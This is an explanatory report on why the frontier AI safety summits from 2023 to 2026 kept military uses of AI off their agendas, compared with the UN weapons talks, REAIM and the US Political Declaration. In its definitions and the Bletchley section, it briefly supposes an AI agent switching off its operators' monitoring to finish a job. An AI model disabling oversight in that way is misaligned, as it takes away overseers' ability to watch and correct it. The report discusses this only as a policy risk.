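# Why the frontier AI safety summits left out military uses, and whether they should have

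## The two sets of meetings and what each was set up to do

Since 2023, governments have discussed the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) in two separate sets of international meetings. One is a series of summits on the most capable AI models, held at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). The other is a looser group of forums on military uses of AI: United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the REAIM conferences, and a US-sponsored declaration. The summits left military use off their agendas, and people who work on AI policy disagree about whether that was wise.

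### Terms

*Frontier AI* means highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. The same model can draft a contract, write software or explain a chemical reaction, and an army can use it as readily as a law firm can.

Much of the worry about frontier AI concerns two kinds of risk. *Misuse risk* is harm from someone using a model as a tool. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives the example of a model that helps a malicious actor obtain the knowledge needed for a chemical or biological weapon. *Loss-of-control risk* is harm from an advanced AI system acting against the intentions of those responsible for it. For example, a software agent with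 a long programming job to finish might switch off its operators' monitoring because the monitoring slows it down, even though nobody wanted the harm.

*Military AI* is a broad term. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), by Steene and Jenks, who both advise the US defence establishment, applies it to payroll software and tools for deciding promotions as well as to weapons and intelligence systems. An *autonomous weapon* can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. One example is a drone that circles over an area and dives on any radar whose signal matches one in its memory. A *decision-support system* sorts information and proposes options to a human, who makes the decision. For example, a program might rank buildings by how likely they are to house an enemy headquarters, and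 an officer would then approve or reject each one.

### The summits on frontier AI

The British government called the first summit and set out five objectives for it beforehand in *About the AI Safety Summit 2023* (UK Government, 2023). Participants were to reach a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, agree on a process for further international work, and identify measures that individual organisations should take. They were also to find areas for joint safety research, including ways of evaluating what a model can do, and to show how safe development would allow people everywhere to benefit. Invitations went to governments, leading AI companies, civil society groups and researchers. The companies had strong reason to attend, since they build the models and one of the objectives concerned their own conduct.

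The series has no founding treaty or fixed membership. Each summit's host government invites the participants and shapes the programme. The name has also changed between hosts, from the AI Safety Summit in Britain to the AI Action Summit in France and then the AI Impact Summit in India.

Governments usually issue a declaration at the end of a summit. According to Palayer and Bruun's summary, at Bletchley Park they recognised that frontier models could pose safety and security risks, particularly in cybersecurity, biotechnology and misinformation. In Seoul, ministers widened the subject to include innovation and inclusivity. A smaller group there also signed a statement of intent to cooperate on safety science. The United States followed this up in November 2024 by holding the first official meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test frontier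 models. The declarations are political statements and place no legal duty on the states that sign them.

Companies have a separate text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024. In it, developers including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver and China's Zhipu promised to work on reducing the risks of their most advanced models. The organisers expected them to report on their progress at the following summit. The commitments are voluntary, and each company carries them out itself.

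The Seoul meeting also received the interim version of a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. It summarises what researchers know about general-purpose AI, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio coordinated the work of experts from a range of countries. A delegation would look there for the evidence behind the declarations, which are short and diplomatic.

### The UN weapons talks

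The oldest of the military forums grew out of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty restricting weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its separate protocols each cover one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. The convention has 128 states parties, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Those states took up autonomous weapons in 2013, and since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the "GGE on LAWS" in UN documents) has led the discussion. The group's central question is whether such weapons need new rules, perhaps in another protocol. Observer states, the International Committee of the Red Cross, campaign groups and academics also attend its meetings.

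The group works by consensus, so a single objecting state can stop a text, which partly explains the slow pace. In 2024, after more than ten years of discussion, the states still had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Palayer and Bruun report that Russia and Türkiye held that a definition had to come before any talk of regulation, while most other states were content with a working description. Delegates also argued over the word "lethal". Many pointed out that whether a weapon kills depends on how someone uses it, and that an autonomous weapon can wound people or destroy property without killing anyone.

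By then many states favoured a two-tier scheme, with a ban on some autonomous weapons and limits on the rest. The group's mandate for 2024 to 2026 was more limited. It was to produce "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so states would write down the possible contents of an agreement and decide later whether it would be a treaty. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft of these elements. The December 2025 version, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), provisionally described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counted if an operator had set the parameters of the target beforehand.

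The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, with different wording. Earlier that day, In den Bosch had put on record how states should read it. According to the United Nations transcript of the session, the test is what a system can do, regardless of its intended purpose or primary function. In den Bosch also said that, in a borderline case, personnel who have themselves picked out a particular enemy formation have determined a "specific group of targets". If they have named only a category of target, and the system itself selects which objects in that category to attack, the description still covers the system.

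Presenting the report to states the following week, in a session that the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* transcribes, In den Bosch went through its other main elements:

- International humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war, applies to these weapons.
- Humans must exercise judgment and control to the extent that compliance with that law requires.
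- States should reduce risks at each stage of a weapon's life, and people must be able to understand how it will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.
- Further measures deal with responsibility and accountability.

The group's 2023 conclusions were in some respects more concrete than these general formulas. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group concluded that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of an operation, train the operators, and not deploy a weapon that cannot comply with international law.

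None of this is new law. Türkiye joined the consensus in September on the express understanding that the elements create no new obligations, and that "must" in the text refers only to duties a state already has. In November 2026 the convention's Review Conference gave the talks a fresh mandate. The Swiss foreign ministry, in a release that Ziegler reproduces, described it as a mandate to begin drafting an instrument on the use of these weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) quotes the operative words: states will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". That instrument could be binding or not. Løvold writes in a newsletter of Lex International, a Geneva group that wants a treaty, and is therefore more pessimistic about the result. The article also shows how the need for consensus shaped the wording. At two in the morning the draft had the verb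 "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both were gone.

The talks are about weapons that act without a human, so they do not cover software that recommends a target to an officer who makes the real decision. This limit matters a good deal for frontier AI, because analysing reports or drafting plans is closer to what a language model does than steering a munition.

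### REAIM

REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) covers the wider field. The Netherlands and South Korea started this series of summits to give governments, companies, academics and others with a stake in the matter a place to discuss how states should govern military AI of every kind. It has met so far in The Hague (February 2023), Seoul (September 2024) and A Coruña, Spain (February 2026). Kenya, Singapore and the United Kingdom co-hosted the Seoul meeting with the two founders. Attendance is by invitation, and Russia was not invited to Seoul because of its invasion of Ukraine. In A Coruña 85 states took part, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore.

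Each of the three summits has ended with a legally non-binding document for states to endorse. The first, the Call to Action, concerns the responsible development, deployment and use of military AI. The Blueprint for Action, from Seoul, is more detailed and lists 20 actions. The states that endorsed it agreed that policy should cover decision-support systems, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations as well as weapons. They accepted that humans remain responsible and accountable, and that people should be able to understand, explain and trace what a military AI system produces. They also noted the need to keep AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Governments discuss a similar misuse risk at the frontier AI summits, so the two sets of meetings already overlap on at least one subject.

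The states that endorsed the Pathways to Action, from A Coruña, pledged to ground military AI in international law and ethical principles, and to adopt national policies that keep humans responsible throughout a system's life. An expert commission that grew out of the first summit went further, asking for a binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent mechanism for dialogue, and a central network of experts to share knowledge, but states took up none of these. RSIS finds the nuclear omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. The Spanish meeting ended without announcing a fourth summit, though the Netherlands and South Korea have carried some of REAIM's ideas into UN General Assembly resolutions.

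### The Political Declaration

The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the first REAIM summit. Few states endorsed the original version. The United States revised it and, among other changes, dropped a passage on AI in nuclear command and control that some governments had read as legitimizing nuclear weapons. On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley Park summit opened, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first states to endorse the new version.

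Only states can endorse the declaration, and doing so does not change their obligations under international law. It consists of ten measures that they "should" take. Steene and Jenks print the text with a commentary, and Steene helped to develop the declaration, so their reading is close to the American government's own. Under the declaration, states should take steps such as legal reviews to ensure they use military AI lawfully. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence applications. Users need enough training to avoid automation bias, the habit of following a machine's recommendation without thinking. States should test systems throughout their life and be able to disengage or deactivate any that behave in unintended ways.

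All these measures can apply to a frontier model, because the endorsing states understand AI broadly, as the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, and do not confine the measures to weapons. But the condition that each military AI capability should have "explicit, well-defined uses" is easier to meet for a missile-warning system than for a model marketed as able to do almost anything. The declaration also calls for methods, data sources and documentation that a state's defence personnel can audit. Steene and Jenks add that this gives nobody outside the defence establishment a right to inspect them.

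Endorsing states promise to make their commitment public, release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out, and keep meeting. At their first plenary, in Washington in March 2024, they formed working groups on assurance (testing, safeguards and human override), accountability (training and documentation) and oversight (legal reviews, supervision by senior officials and unintended bias).

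| Forum | Host or sponsor | Subject | Participants | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit series | A different host each time: UK, South Korea, France, India | Frontier AI: its risks and, from Seoul on, innovation and inclusivity | Governments, AI companies, researchers, civil society | None: declarations and voluntary company commitments |
| UN weapons talks | States parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Lethal autonomous weapons | States parties, with observer states, the Red Cross, campaigners and academics | None so far; status of the planned instrument undecided |
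| REAIM | Founded by the Netherlands and South Korea; Spain hosted in 2026 | Military AI of every kind | Invited states, companies, academics, civil society | None |
| Political Declaration | United States | Military AI of every kind | Endorsing states only | None |

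## How military use was kept off the summit agendas, 2023 to 2026

Britain wrote the agenda for the first summit in the autumn of 2023. Later hosts added subjects, but not military use. They mostly defined their topic so that it excluded armed forces, and other officials dealt with military use at separate events, sometimes on the same day and in the same city.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

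The UK government's scope paper, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined AI safety broadly, as preventing and reducing harms from AI, deliberate or accidental, to anyone from a single person to a whole nation. Harm from an air strike ordered on a faulty machine recommendation would fit that definition. But the summit was to concentrate on two risks, misuse and loss of control. The examples of misuse involved a "bad actor" getting a model's help to carry out a biological or cyber attack, develop dangerous technologies, or interfere in critical systems. The government listed the need to combat "misuse of models by non-state actors" among its reasons for an international conversation.

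That phrase excludes armies for two reasons. An army belongs to a state, and soldiers who use a model for the purpose their government bought it for are not misusing it in the paper's sense, however much damage follows. The paper never uses the words "military" or "defence". It also contains no military exemption, which the government did not need because its definition of the subject already left armies out.

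The definition of loss of control excludes military uses less clearly. A model that acts against its operators' intentions is dangerous whoever they are, and the wording does not limit the risk to civilian operators. A naval planning agent that switched off its own monitoring would fit. The government also wanted the summit to consider some narrow systems (AI built for a single task) with potentially dangerous capabilities. A delegation could have used this text to raise a military case.

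The government explained its other omissions more fully. It named misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation as serious risks that existing international processes and national policy could handle better, and pointed to work at the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process. It mentioned neither the UN weapons talks nor REAIM, which had met in The Hague that February. The scope paper alone does not show whether the government had considered military use and left it to other forums, or had not discussed it.

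James Cartlidge, then minister for defence procurement, had ruled out discussing military uses at the summit some weeks earlier, when he appeared before the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee on 7 September 2023. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records that a member asked him whether AI in weapons raised special ethical issues. Cartlidge cited the coming summit as proof that the government took public anxiety about AI seriously, but added that "defence will not be included in that". He repeated the point near the end of the session and gave no reason either time.

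Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, asked Cartlidge directly whether autonomous weapons would be a significant strand of the summit. Browne pointed out that Britain had recently held the UN Security Council's first debate on AI during its presidency, and that the Secretary-General had called there for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by 2026. Cartlidge defended the UN weapons talks as an effective forum and listed other places where Britain discussed such matters, including NATO and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. He did not return to the subject of the summit. He later said that the science and technology department led on AI across government, while the Ministry of Defence had its own AI strategy.

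The exclusion of military use is better established than the motive for it, because a serving minister stated the exclusion twice. Cartlidge's answers mention that other forums already existed and that another ministry was in charge, but he did not present either fact as the reason, so the hosts' motive remains an inference.

Officials evidently thought general-purpose AI was relevant to defence. At the same hearing Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, deputy commander of UK Strategic Command, described how it could help train software to recognise enemy tanks. An army's own pictures may show tanks mostly against dark-green European countryside, which is little help in a desert or the Arctic. Until recently people had to build the missing images by hand. Copinger-Symes was fairly confident that a generative model could now take one picture of a tank and show it in many landscapes and camouflage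 patterns. He also told the AI in Weapons Systems Committee that the armed forces had used commercially available AI tools during the evacuation from Sudan that year, to find gatherings of civilians and safe places to move people. Most of the specifically military systems were still in research and development.

The summit opened on 1 November at Bletchley Park, the centre of British codebreaking in the Second World War. The government introduced the site as "the birthplace of computer science" in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration agreed there by 28 countries and the European Union, published in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), does not mention armed forces, defence or weapons. The signatories wrote of "potential intentional misuse" and of unintended problems of control. They did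 not limit misuse to non-state actors, so the declaration is slightly wider than the scope paper. They referred five times to further work in existing forums but did not name any. Two signatories, Israel and Ukraine, were then at war, and Palayer and Bruun single out the fighting in Gaza and Ukraine for its reported uses of military AI.

The discussions behind the declaration are a better test than the declaration itself, because a text that many governments must accept is bound to leave things out. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) gives the chairs' accounts of the eight roundtables held on the first day. Weapons come up once, when the misuse group observes that the latest models make it slightly easier for less sophisticated "bad actors" to design biological or chemical ones. The group on loss of control came closest to a military question when it concluded that there are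 some decisions people should not hand to an AI system, which is very near the central issue of the UN weapons talks. The summary gives no example of such a decision, military or civilian. Three of the chairs were government ministers, from Canada, Singapore and Britain, with portfolios in science, innovation and communications.

The summaries also show that the agenda was broader in practice than the two-risk scope set out on paper, though it still did not include defence. One roundtable discussed crime, election disruption and inequality, although the scope paper had left wider societal harms to other processes. Matt Clifford, one of the Prime Minister's two representatives for the summit, told a House of Commons committee a week later that the AI Safety Institute had prepared a demonstration on social bias, in which the model gave less ambitious advice when a prompt contained cues that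 the user was working class. According to the UK Parliament transcript, Clifford cited this to rebut reports that the organisers had excluded the topic.

Britain did address national security, which can make its position on military use look inconsistent. Emran Mian, a senior official in the science and technology department, told the same committee that the institute's advisory board included the head of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and that the institute could not be fully open about tests of the most sensitive capabilities. The companies present on the second day had also agreed to testing for extreme national security risks. All of this was meant to protect the state, and the institute's testers wanted to know what an attacker could do with a model. The state's own possible military use of the same model was a separate matter, and neither official raised it when the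 committee asked who had felt left out of the summit or what future summits would cover.

### The announcement at the US Embassy

While delegates were in the roundtables on 1 November, US Vice President Kamala Harris was speaking in London about military AI, among other things. Six days earlier, Allen (2023) had announced in *Statement by Press Secretary to the Vice President Kirsten Allen* that Harris would give a policy speech in London on the first day and attend the summit at Bletchley Park on the second.

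Harris (2023) argued in *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that a definition of AI safety had to cover the "full spectrum of AI risk". She was speaking at the US Embassy the day before she was due to join the summit. She accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons were profound threats, but questioned whether they were the only ones that deserved the word "existential". Her other examples included a pensioner who loses health cover because of a faulty algorithm and a father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition.

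She then discussed the American principles for military AI, which include legal reviews and a commitment to international humanitarian law. She announced that 30 states (31 in the written list) had newly joined the United States in endorsing the Political Declaration, and she asked more to follow.

The US and British governments grouped the same topics differently on the same day. The White House fact sheet for the trip listed the Political Declaration alongside the new US AI Safety Institute and draft rules for the government's own use of AI, so it covered both military norms and frontier model testing. Britain included only the testing at Bletchley Park, although it endorsed the Political Declaration that day, as did nine other states with delegations at the summit. These governments were plainly willing to discuss military AI, but they did so in a separate document, which the United States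 announced at a different venue.

Neither the speech nor the fact sheet explains why Harris spoke at the embassy. She may have been respecting the host's agenda, or simply have thought an embassy the natural place for a speech about American policy. The timing shows that news about military AI could come out during the summit without becoming part of its agenda.

### South Korea's two summits, 2024

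Clifford and Mian expected later summits to keep the scope Britain had set. Clifford told the UK Parliament that South Korea and France had accepted the next two meetings on the basis that they would be AI safety summits, though the hosts would make the final decision on the agenda. Mian said, "We set a lot of the tram lines by hosting the first one."

South Korea inherited a safety summit agenda that left out military use, although it was also a founder of REAIM, the summit series on military AI, and was due to host its next meeting. It could have merged the two meetings or made one a session of the other. Instead, it held them in Seoul less than four months apart and assigned them to different ministries.

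| | AI Seoul Summit | REAIM summit |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 21–22 May 2024 | 9–10 September 2024 |
| South Korean ministry in charge | Science and ICT, for the ministers' session | Foreign Affairs and National Defence |
| Co-hosts | United Kingdom | Netherlands, Kenya, Singapore, United Kingdom |
| Participants | Governments, AI companies, researchers, civil society | Invited states, companies, academics, civil society |
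| Main texts | Leaders' declaration, ministers' statement, statement of intent on safety science, Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Blueprint for Action |

Britain co-hosted both summits, so two governments ran a frontier AI summit and a military AI summit in the same year and kept the agendas apart. This looks more like ordinary administration than lack of interest or ignorance of the other forum. A science ministry invites AI developers and the institutes that test their models, while a defence ministry invites soldiers and the diplomats who handle arms control. Once each ministry has its own guest list and draft text, combining the agendas takes deliberate effort.

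The ministers' text and the Blueprint describe much the same danger from weapons of mass destruction, but only the Blueprint, which came from the military forum, includes governments among those who might cause it. In May the ministers described two severe risks from the British scope paper. One was a model that could help non-state actors develop, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and the other was a model that could evade human oversight. The scope paper had also limited the first risk to non-state actors. The Blueprint, which states endorsed in September, refers to preventing AI from aiding the spread of weapons of mass destruction to both state and non-state actors.

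For a decade, discussion of military AI had mostly been about autonomous weapons. Palayer and Bruun report that since 2023 it has expanded to decision-support systems for targeting, planning and intelligence analysis. Much of that work involves text, images and plans, which general-purpose models handle well. The subjects of the two Seoul meetings therefore overlapped more than those of a similar pair would have a few years earlier.

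### Paris, February 2025

France came closest to bringing the subjects together. Its AI Action Summit, held at the Grand Palais on 10 and 11 February 2025, had a much broader agenda than the British summit. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) introduced the event by describing the changes AI could bring to health, education and labour. The main statement, in the copy released by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), opens with the public interest, digital divides and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The Élysée list of signatories includes international bodies, universities and the AI company Hugging Face as well as governments. With an agenda this broad, the argument that frontier safety needed a small, focused meeting no longer explained why defence was absent.

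The armed forces had their own event on the afternoon of the first day, across the Seine at the École Militaire. According to the programme in the French Ministry of Defence's *AI Action Summit* (2025), these "Military Talks" were for military delegations, manufacturers, diplomats and researchers. The speakers included Admiral Pierre Vandier, NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Transformation, and Bertrand Rondepierre, who ran the French defence ministry's AI agency. Defence firms held an exhibition. On one panel, speakers from the defence company Thales and from research and testing organisations discussed how to evaluate and qualify AI models. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute moderated another, titled "Frontier AI in Defence: Opportunities and Risks".

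That title combines the two subjects that the summit series had kept separate since Bletchley Park. So people discussed frontier models in armed forces during the Paris summit, but in another building and with a largely different audience. The two events shared at least one theme. France had made AI's use of energy and resources a concern of the summit, and the military programme had a panel on "frugal AI", meaning models that need less of both. Armed forces have a practical reason to want such models, because computing power and electricity are scarce on a battlefield.

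Tilenni (2025) reports in *Paris AI Action Summit* that Sébastien Lecornu, the French defence minister, opened the talks with an ambition for France to be Europe's leading military AI power and one of the top three in the world. Tilenni also describes an agreement from the same days between Mistral AI and the European defence company Helsing to jointly develop models that combine vision, language and action, to help people and AI work together on the battlefield. Mistral had attended the second day of the Bletchley summit and signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, so a company involved in the summit series was doing defence business during a summit that left defence off its main programme.

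France also published a declaration at the summit on keeping human control in AI-enabled weapon systems. According to France's later submission to the UN Secretary-General, *Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239*, supporting states promise not to authorise an autonomous weapon to make a life-or-death decision while it operates completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. France counts 28 supporting countries, while an account from shortly after the summit gives 26, mainly European.

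The word "completely" makes the promise narrow, since a drone that hunts within an area and for a type of target chosen by an officer is arguably still under some control and certainly under a chain of command. The promise also covers only decisions by weapons, so it excludes a language model that drafts a target list for a human to approve. France goes further elsewhere in its submission, arguing that an operator or commander must be able to judge whether a system's results are correct and discard them if necessary. That standard would cover decision-support software, but it is France's own position and, by France's description, the other supporters did not promise it in Paris.

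Accounts differ on how far this changed the pattern. Sofia Romansky, an analyst at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) who spoke on one of the military panels, argued that it broke with the status quo. In HCSS's *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky*, she acknowledged that the summit was mainly about civilian AI but thought that the talks and the declaration had addressed military use directly. The organisers described the talks more modestly. The Ministère des Armées' press note, *Sommet pour l'action sur l'IA* (2025), places them "en marge" (on the margins) of the summit.

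Romansky has a point if Paris is compared with London. In 2023 a visiting government made the military announcement at its own embassy, whereas in 2025 the host government organised the military event and tied a declaration on weapons to the summit by name. A diplomat could now cite Paris as a precedent. But the weapons declaration was a separate text with its own, much shorter list of supporters, and a state could sign the main statement without taking any position on military AI.

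### February 2026 and the next host

A year later the two series met within two weeks of each other, largely by accident. REAIM's third summit was due in September 2025 but slipped to February 2026, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin in the 2026 edition of *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. States met for it in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February, and the AI Impact Summit opened in New Delhi on 16 February.

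In 2026, states at the military forum in A Coruña, Spain, took up a concern of the other summit series. Their text, which the Spanish Foreign Ministry published, warns in a passage on assurance that capabilities may advance faster than the methods for checking them. It gives as examples artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and "even Artificial Superintelligence", which usually means AI that far exceeds them. Fears about such systems were a large part of why Britain called the Bletchley summit.

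India did not make the corresponding move. Its government organised the summit around seven themes, including skills, social inclusion, science, access to AI resources, and safe and trusted AI. None was defence or military use. The summit emphasised what AI could do for development, and it was further from Bletchley's two risks than any earlier summit. Britain had left out military use by choosing a narrow subject, whereas India omitted it from a very broad agenda.

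Switzerland is to host the next summit in 2027 in Geneva, where the UN weapons talks already meet. As host, the Swiss government can decide whether to add a military item to the agenda.

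## The case for keeping military use out of the summits

The summit hosts seldom explained why they left out military use, so the case for leaving it out has to be pieced together from what ministers, officials and researchers said about related questions. Six arguments emerge, and they do not all support the same conclusion. One of them, if it were right, would count against the UN weapons talks as much as against discussing military use at a summit.

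### Getting China into the room

Ten weeks before the Bletchley summit, the British MP Darren Jones linked the discussion of military AI to China's attendance in UKTN's *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety*. He thought China should attend and that, if it did, "the military aspect will be off the agenda". He thought tensions between China and the United States, and the importance of arms manufacturing to the British economy, would make the subject too difficult. If China stayed away, he expected some discussion of military AI but no conclusion.

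According to UKTN's *China should be at UK's AI summit, says Labour's Darren Jones* (2023), Jones was an opposition Labour MP who chaired the Business and Trade Select Committee. The article is an informed outsider's forecast, which was right about the agenda but is not evidence of the government's reasons.

The first premise of the argument is that a summit on frontier AI achieves little without the two countries that lead the field. The second is that those two would stay away, or come only to obstruct, if the agenda included military uses of AI. British ministers held the first premise. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) reports that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, defended the invitation to China by saying there could be no serious AI strategy without trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI, said in City A.M.'s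 *UK minister* that it would not be safe for China to have one method of ensuring safety and the rest of the world another.

Nobody in the government is on record stating the second premise, though it was plausible at the time. Two days before the summit, Chatham House still thought China might withdraw because the United States had just tightened export controls on advanced AI chips. A session on military AI would have given Chinese officials another reason not to attend.

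In a parallel case at the UN General Assembly, officials did describe leaving out military uses as a choice. In March 2024 all 193 members adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI by consensus, with Russia and China among its backers. An official said in Roll Call's *UN passes US-led resolution on AI technologies* (2024) that the Biden administration had decided to handle military uses separately. This fits Jones's reasoning well, but the official did not say that consensus depended on the omission.

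China and the United States have nonetheless discussed military AI when it suited them. In November 2024 their leaders agreed to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives this agreement as an example of rivals acting together to reduce a risk. A defender of keeping military use out of the summits can answer that the two leaders agreed to this privately, not in front of 26 other governments.

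But Bletchley also held separate sessions. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Clifford, Sunak's summit representative, said that on the second day Sunak chaired a "like-mindeds-only" session on security testing while ministers from all 28 countries, including China, met separately. He attributed the split to jurisdiction, because Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's markets. China missed the security session but still signed the declaration, so including one sensitive topic would not necessarily have driven countries away from the whole summit. This does not settle whether leaving out military use won lasting agreement.

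### Shared dangers and rival advantages

A second argument rests on states' shared interests. Singer (2024), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, wrote in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* that no country wants terrorists to develop bioweapons easily or powerful AI systems to lie to their developers. Britain and China could cooperate on those dangers even with little trust between them. Singer favoured emergency preparedness agreements, a framework for safety assurance and independent research on verification. These measures were attractive partly because they were unlikely to improve China's offensive capabilities or reveal Western ones. Cooperation on military AI would, almost by definition, be likely to do one or the other.

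Two simple games show why the difference matters. In the first, rival states A and B each decide whether to put safeguards on their frontier models against terrorist misuse and loss of control. In the second, each decides whether to limit its military AI. The numbers are invented, and a state prefers outcomes where its number is higher.

*Illustration: payoffs to A and B, with A's first*

| A's choice | B's choice | Safeguards on frontier models | Limits on military AI |
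|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Hold back | Press ahead | 1, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Press ahead | Hold back | 3, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Press ahead | Press ahead | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

With safeguards, if B holds back, A gets 4 by also holding back and 3 by pressing ahead, because what A gains by skipping the safeguards does not make up for a greater chance of a disaster that would hit A as well. If B presses ahead, A gets 2 by following and 1 by holding back, because in holding back it would bear the burden of safeguards and still be exposed to B's models. Each state will therefore hold back if it trusts the other to do so. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

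With military AI, A does better by pressing ahead whatever B does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if B holds back, and 2 rather than 1 if B also presses ahead. The same is true for B, so both press ahead and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by keeping to the limits. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which trust alone does not solve.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models on game-theoretic scenarios, treats the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. It uses a prisoner's dilemma for a scenario in which the defence minister of a mid-sized state negotiates with a rival over drones that can kill without human confirmation.

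The table also shows what might go wrong if a summit combined the subjects. Suppose governments negotiated a single package, and a state that broke one half of it would break both. If its partner kept the package, a state would get 7 for keeping it (4 + 3) and also 7 for breaking it (3 + 4). The state would no longer have the clear reason to comply that it had under an agreement on safeguards alone.

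That result depends on the numbers, however. If mutual safeguards were worth 6 to each state instead of 4, keeping the package would bring each state 9, and breaking it would still bring only 7. Each state would then have a reason to respect limits on military AI that it would break if those limits were agreed separately. So linking the subjects can make sense if governments fear the shared danger enough.

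A more serious difficulty is that both games involve the same models. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that civilian and military AI are the same technology in different settings, and that it is impossible to restrict one while permitting the other. This goes too far, since a government can forbid a use, such as letting a model approve air strikes, without forbidding the model. The argument is more convincing about development, where one decision to build a stronger model changes the stakes in both games.

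*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) models a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, which supports the idea that states have a shared interest in restraint. But military fears are part of the model, because it holds that states have a strategic reason to race only if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. In its worked example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds itself, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so on those figures alone, building looks safer. American officials could lower that 20% estimate by gaining confidence in Chinese restraint, but they could hardly do so without learning something about the plans of the Chinese armed forces.

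More recent work has the same tension. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), China and the United States both have a vital interest in averting an AI race, yet China may feel compelled to join one if it comes to believe one is under way. Singer also thought a deceptive system would be especially unwelcome inside military systems or critical infrastructure. The two countries do share an interest in avoiding these dangers, but some of what they both fear would happen inside a military.

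### Forums and law that already exist

In December 2023 the House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems called for swift agreement on an international instrument covering lethal autonomous weapons. The UK Government's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) rejected the need for new law. It described international humanitarian law as an effective and "technology-agnostic" framework, meaning that the law applies to what an armed force does, whatever tools it uses. An attack aimed at civilians is unlawful whether an officer or a program picked the target. The government considered the UN weapons talks "the most appropriate international forum" for further negotiations.

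The British government kept this position after Labour took office. When an MP asked in June 2025 whether the rules on autonomous weapons were adequate, Luke Pollard, the minister for the armed forces, again relied on humanitarian law, according to Westminster Brief.

American officials used a similar argument about the 2024 General Assembly resolution. FedScoop's *UN passes first standalone AI resolution* reports that one official defended the omission of military uses by saying that "ample places" already existed to discuss them. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador to the UN, hoped the dialogue behind the resolution would become a model for later talks on the responsible military use of AI, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). On this view the separation would be temporary, because governments would start with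 civilian AI, which is easier, and later apply what they learned to military AI.

In *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, Harack (2024), a researcher at Oxford, gives another reason to begin with civilian AI, which is that it appears to be ahead of military AI. Harack counts military use among the legitimate concerns but wants civilian AI to be a major focus of governance.

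The UN talks do not cover decision-support systems, so they help little with frontier models. For military AI more widely, the British reply listed other forums the government took part in, including REAIM, NATO and the AI Partnership for Defense, a group of 16 like-minded countries. China belongs to neither NATO nor the partnership. Jones, who expected military AI to stay off the summit's agenda, wrote in UKTN that the UN talks were at a standstill and that Britain had blocked them at some stages.

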